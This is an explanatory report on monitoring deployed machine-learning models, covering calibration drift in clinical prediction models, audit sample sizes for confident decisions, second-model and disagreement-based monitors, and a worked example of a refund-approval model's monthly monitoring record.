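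Ranking isn't always so durable. Guan and colleagues also describe a study of UK heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence of declining performance in five models. In a study of hospital deaths in Maryland, models stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined.

Evidence from live hospital systems is thinner. The developers of the German models had previously tested their approach in live use, where the average AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.948 on old records. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank cases. The developers also cite a sepsis model that another hospital shut down after its alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The alert rate is the share of scores above a threshold, and its rise was enough to make the hospital act. The rise alone doesn't show how much of it came from sicker patients and how much from false alarms.

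### How organisations watch their systems

The available accounts suggest that teams track their models' outputs more often than whether those outputs are correct. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. Six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, such as the fraction predicted to be positive. The share of predictions made with high confidence would fall in this category, but the researchers don't count it separately. Four groups tracked outcomes such as sales, and three tracked accuracy when feedback was available.

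One practitioner expected about 5% of cases to be positive and said a jump to 20% would mean something was wrong with either the population or the model. Practitioners also complained of many false alarms. One team reduced them by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as a shift in predictions and a rise in missing input data.

Two groups said they obtained missing outcome data by setting aside part of their traffic, for which the model makes predictions but the system doesn't act on them. For instance, if a model flags customers as likely to leave, the company can see how many of them leave when it does nothing. Other teams said that regulation or the risk of losses prevented them from doing this.

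Several groups relied on people noticing mistakes. One practitioner called colleagues "our monitoring tool". At the same organisation, a faulty filter had been removing a quarter of the data, and the practitioner thought it took a few months for anyone to notice.

Focus groups record what people say they do, and the researchers didn't inspect any dashboards or alarms. Seven groups are also too few to show how common each practice is.

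Practitioners reported related problems to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025. NIST AI 800-4, the institute's guide to monitoring challenges (Rao et al., March 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. Participants reported missing ground truth, as well as trouble detecting drift and deciding what level of performance to treat as normal. One said it is often unclear what to do once monitoring finds an anomaly.

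Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Charting confidence scores carries this risk. Another worry was Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people are pressured to improve it. Rao and colleagues recorded these concerns but did not estimate how many organisations share them.

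### Language models at work

The injury coder has been a language model since 2021. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) explains that the bureau fine-tuned a pretrained open-source model on injury cases. This case shows that an organisation can run a language model behind a confidence threshold for years and publish how often the model passes it.

The published record doesn't show how often the automatic codes were right. Oh's talk gives no accuracy figure for the new model, and the 2017 test covered earlier models. The bureau may well have the data, since the recommendations in Measure's slides include holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the system.

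The injury coder's score is a calculated probability, so even a complete record of the coder would reveal little about systems that write out their own confidence. The findings on stated confidence come from tests such as RadLE 2.0, in which researchers chose the questions and knew the answers. Users bring a different mix of easy and hard cases, and that mix can change from month to month.

The model can change too. Guan and colleagues cite a study that put the same radiology exam questions to GPT-4 several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. If that happened in a working system, a chart of stated confidence would reflect changes in both the model and the cases.

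To separate them, an operator would have to log each score with the model version, the prompt version and the threshold in use at the time. The operator would also need outcomes for some of the decisions the system made without review. If people check only the low-scoring cases, nobody learns how many high-scoring answers are wrong.

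## What checked cases and second models add

If people review only the low-scoring decisions, a system could get one in ten of its confident decisions wrong for years without any of those errors appearing in the review records. People also wouldn't know whether the threshold for review is in the right place. Finding out requires checking a random sample of the confident decisions too, as recommended in the slides on the labour bureau's injury coder.

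### Auditing the confident decisions

An audit is informative even if it finds no errors. If a fraction $p$ of the high-confidence decisions are wrong, the chance that $n$ independent checks find no error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An audit that finds no errors in 300 decisions puts the error rate below about 1%, and one that finds none in 60 puts it below about 5%. If the auditor finds six errors in 300, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

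These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If she misses a fifth of them, the limit after 300 clean checks is about 1.25% instead of 1%. Auditors are more likely to miss an error if they can see the system's answer and its high score, so they should decide each case before looking at either.

Detecting a fall in accuracy takes more work. Suppose an operator wants an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy has dropped from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The approximate number of checks is

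$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_0 - a_1}\right)^2 .$$

Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 820 checks, or 16 weeks at 50 a week. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes only about 150. Both figures apply only if the original 95% is known. If it is also estimated from an audit, detecting the smaller fall takes about 1,740 checks in each period.

An audit can also test the threshold if the auditor samples score bands separately. Suppose 8,000 decisions a month score at least 0.9, and she checks 200 from each of two bands.

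| Score | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Above 0.95 | 6,000 | 200 | 4 | 120 |

The estimated error rate is 320 in 8,000, or 4%. Dividing the 24 errors found by the 400 checks would give 6%, which is too high because the lower band is overrepresented in the sample. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would send another 2,000 decisions to reviewers, who could catch about 200 of the 320 errors.

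### Watching calibration as outcomes arrive

For some systems, the true outcomes eventually become known without an audit. Hospitals, for example, learn which patients died or developed a complication. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses such outcomes to check calibration continuously.

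The first part of their system is a dynamic calibration curve, which estimates how often the predicted event happens at each level of predicted risk. After each outcome, the system adjusts the curve slightly to fit it. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% start having complications 28% of the time, the curve's estimate for them gradually rises from 20% to 28%.

The second part monitors an adaptive window of recent cases for growing miscalibration. A detector of this kind typically compares the older and newer cases in its window. While they are similar, the window grows, which makes the comparison more sensitive. When they differ by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older cases. The system also identifies data that engineers can use to update the model, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the researchers work. The system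 detected calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies.

Tracking only how well a model ranks patients could miss this kind of drift. The kidney injury models described earlier ranked patients as well as before while their calibration worsened. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found the same for models that predict deaths within 30 days of admission to US veterans' hospitals.

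Window length affects repairs as well as alarms. A short window follows changes quickly but may hold too few cases, while a long one includes cases from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, settled on the latest 2,000 patients for updating its model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked best and was least sensitive to the choice of window.

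Outcomes that arrive early can give a skewed picture. Customers may report a stolen card within days, but nobody reports that a payment was genuine. Solozobov describes a partial remedy, learning how quickly outcomes usually arrive. If customers normally report 40% of frauds within ten days, and they have reported 20 among payments that are ten days old, the estimated total for those payments is 50 frauds. The estimate becomes wrong if customers start reporting fraud faster or slower than before.

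### Making a few checks go further

When checks are expensive, a second model can judge many more cases than people can. Its judgements will contain errors, but the human checks reveal how large those errors are on average. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this idea to estimate a system's error rate:

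$$\text{estimate} = \eta\,\bar{m}_{\text{unchecked}} + \bigl(\bar{e}_{\text{checked}} - \eta\,\bar{m}_{\text{checked}}\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the error rate according to the second model, $\bar{e}$ is the error rate according to the people, and $\eta$ is the weight given to the second model.

For example, suppose a system makes 1,100 decisions and people check a random 100 of them. On the other 1,000, the second model disagrees with the system 12% of the time, which suggests an error rate of 12%. On the checked cases, it disagrees 11% of the time, but people find that 9% of the system's decisions are wrong. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is 12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

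This can be more precise than the 100 checks alone. If the second model judges 96 of the 100 correctly, its mistakes vary less from sample to sample than the system's own errors. The standard deviation of the estimate then falls from 2.9 percentage points to 2.2, about what 160 human checks would give. The method chooses $\eta$ from earlier data, so a second model whose judgements have been uninformative gets little weight.

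Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests a fresh sample every month and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using limits that remain valid however often the operator checks. Their monitor calculates a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment and an upper limit on the original error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

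If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most a level that the operator sets. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the second model or the kind of shift, but it requires the checked cases to be a random sample of current ones. Because people supply the true answers for these cases, the monitor can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

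Each time step in the experiments had one checked case and 15 unchecked ones. The table shows when the average error rate passed the limit and when the two monitors raised their alarms.

| Task | Limit passed | Alarm with a second model | Alarm with checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions that became harder | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

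The second model shortened the delay by about 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. A monitor that used no checked cases raised no alarm during the image test. On the questions, a stronger second model raised the alarm earlier, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model.

These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high. A lower limit would delay the alarms. The monitor also reacts slowly to a problem that begins after a long good period, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. If a system has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 steps and then 15%, the average takes another 250 steps to reach 7%.

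### Monitors that compare models

Some monitors use disagreement between models without any checked cases. One of them, D3M, comes from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers train a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one.
2. They take batches of old cases, draw many alternative sets of answers from that range, and record how often each set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers. They keep the highest disagreement rate for each batch.
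3. They do the same with each new batch, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest rate is unusually large compared with the old ones.

The idea is that a shift matters if it brings in cases on which plausible versions of the model would disagree. The versions should still agree on cases that are unfamiliar but easy. The table shows how often several monitors raised an alarm on batches of 50 cases from three datasets on which accuracy had fallen. In the D3M tests, the false-alarm rate on unchanged data was below 10%.

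| Monitor | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Separately trained ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The method in the first row is the closest to charting confidence scores. On the photographs, which differed subtly from the old ones, it did little better than raising alarms at random 10% of the time. Both disagreement methods did much better, and D3M also doesn't need the original training data once the model is in use.

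D3M's detection rate was unreliable on the heart records, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. D3M also needs careful tuning. But it worked as intended on hospital records. A model that predicted deaths within 14 days lost little accuracy in the years after its training, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, accuracy fell and D3M detected the shift.

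D3M requires control over how the classifier is built, which a hospital that buys a commercial product doesn't have. A team at Stanford University designed its Ensembled Monitoring Model for that situation. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes its use with a product that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other networks, trained separately for the same task, also analyze each scan, and the number that agree with the product serves as a confidence score.

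The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans with known answers.

| Agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The error rate was four times as high when at least one network disagreed, so agreement is clearly informative. But the main weakness of second models is that they can make the same errors as the first. All six systems got the 138 scans in the top row wrong. Most of these scans contained very faint bleeds or other features that closely resembled bleeding. They make up 23% of the product's 592 errors, though Fang and colleagues describe them as a small percentage of all scans.

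Independent errors would almost never coincide like this. If each of the five networks were wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the others and the product, all five would share the product's mistake only 0.03% of the time ($0.2^5$), or in less than one of the 592 errors. Models make the same mistakes when they learn from similar data or when the image doesn't contain enough information. Five more networks trained on the same scans would probably repeat many of these mistakes, but an auditor with other evidence, such as a later scan, can find them.

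The value of the alerts depends on how common bleeding is. The researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every error in the scans flagged for closer review. When 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the flagged positive findings improved the accuracy of positive findings by a relative 38%, and the rate of unnecessary reviews was 0.14%. For negative findings, which were already 98% accurate, the improvement was 0.41% and the rate of unnecessary reviews was 1.4%. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital should audit it for each group.

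### Which failures each signal can detect

Solozobov compares seven kinds of evidence that an operator can use while waiting for outcomes. The table gives his ratings of how well each detects three kinds of change.

| Evidence | New mix of cases | New correct answers | New frequency of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's scores | Strong | None | Weak |
| Distribution of the inputs | Strong | None | None |
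| Confidence and uncertainty | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Complaints, overrides and review rates | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Approximate labels from other sources | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

The high-confidence share belongs with the first and third rows, which are weakest when the correct answers have changed. Complaints and early outcomes arrive more slowly but give some evidence of whether decisions were right. Disagreement between models is rated "moderate", but two fixed models can't reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. A second model trained on more recent outcomes might reveal such a shift.

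Solozobov tested only the first three rows, on about 590,000 online payments. He altered the data in three ways and checked whether the combined signal responded in each of five monthly periods. It responded in all five when he added noise to the inputs and when he changed both inputs and labels. It responded in none when he relabelled frauds as legitimate, even though the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last period.

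The two perfect results are less impressive than they look, because Solozobov counted a detection when the signal differed from its value on the same month's data without the alteration. An operator has no unaltered copy to compare with and must distinguish a shift from ordinary variation between months. The ratings for the other four rows are Solozobov's judgement, so they are best read as a guide to which kinds of evidence complement each other.

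### Giving the results to the people who decide

Audit results can also help the people who work with a system's answers. In a controlled experiment with 272 participants, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the system had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, while telling them its overall accuracy didn't help.

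A note that the system was right on only 31 of 50 checked cases like this one gives people a reason to doubt this particular answer, which an overall accuracy of 90% does not. The participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system.

Other experiments suggest that such information doesn't always help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of puzzles without help and 53.5% to 60.5% with various kinds of AI support. Adding the model's predicted probabilities didn't significantly improve results compared with showing only its answer. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), doctors read prostate scans with AI help. Feedback on performance didn't significantly improve their results, and they did worse than the AI alone because they relied on it too little. The records of similar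 cases may have worked better because they were specific to each decision, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

### A monitoring record for one system

The invented example of the shop that uses a model to approve or refuse refund requests shows how these measurements fit together. The model makes 10,000 decisions a month. Those with scores of at least 0.9 take effect automatically, and staff review the rest. An auditor also checks 400 random automatic decisions a month, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. About one in six of the checked decisions concerns goods from outside sellers.

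| Measure | November | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence share | 80% | 68% | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 91% | 88% | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 96% | 96% | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Accuracy below the threshold | 70% | 70% | 62% | 55% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 88% | 83% | 91% | 88% |
| Above the threshold, own goods | 96% | 96% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
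| Above the threshold, outside sellers | 96% | 97% | 87% | 94% | 78% |

Overall accuracy is the model's accuracy before staff correct anything, with each side of the threshold weighted by its share of cases. For November, it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 91%. The shop fixes each problem before the next month shown.

In January, unwanted gifts bring in more difficult requests. The share of requests above the threshold falls by 12 points, but accuracy on each side of it stays the same, and average confidence still matches overall accuracy. The shop therefore doesn't need to repair the model, but it does need enough staff to review 3,200 requests instead of 2,000.

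In March, the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The share and average confidence are the same as in November, but errors among the automatic decisions rise from about 320 to 960. The auditor finds that most of the new errors involve requests made between day 15 and day 30. The shop should send these requests to staff until it updates the model.

In May, the share of decisions that skip review rises by 12 points while the model's overall accuracy stays the same. Accuracy among the decisions that skip review falls from 96% to 94% in an audit of 400. That fall could be chance, but according to the change log, the model's supplier has rescaled the scores. About 1,200 more decisions now skip review, and about 230 more errors get through. The shop should restore the old scale or use the audited cases to choose a new threshold.

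In July, outside sellers start setting their own refund terms. The share and average confidence again match November's, and accuracy above the threshold falls by only 3 points. The breakdown shows that the whole problem is in refund requests for outside sellers' goods, where the model is right on 52 of 67 checked decisions. Staff should review those requests while the model continues to handle the shop's own goods.

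This audit could have missed a smaller problem. Detecting a fall from 96% to 90% for outside sellers would take about 90 checks, so the shop might check 100 of their requests every month. It would then have to weight the two groups by their true sizes when calculating accuracy above the threshold.
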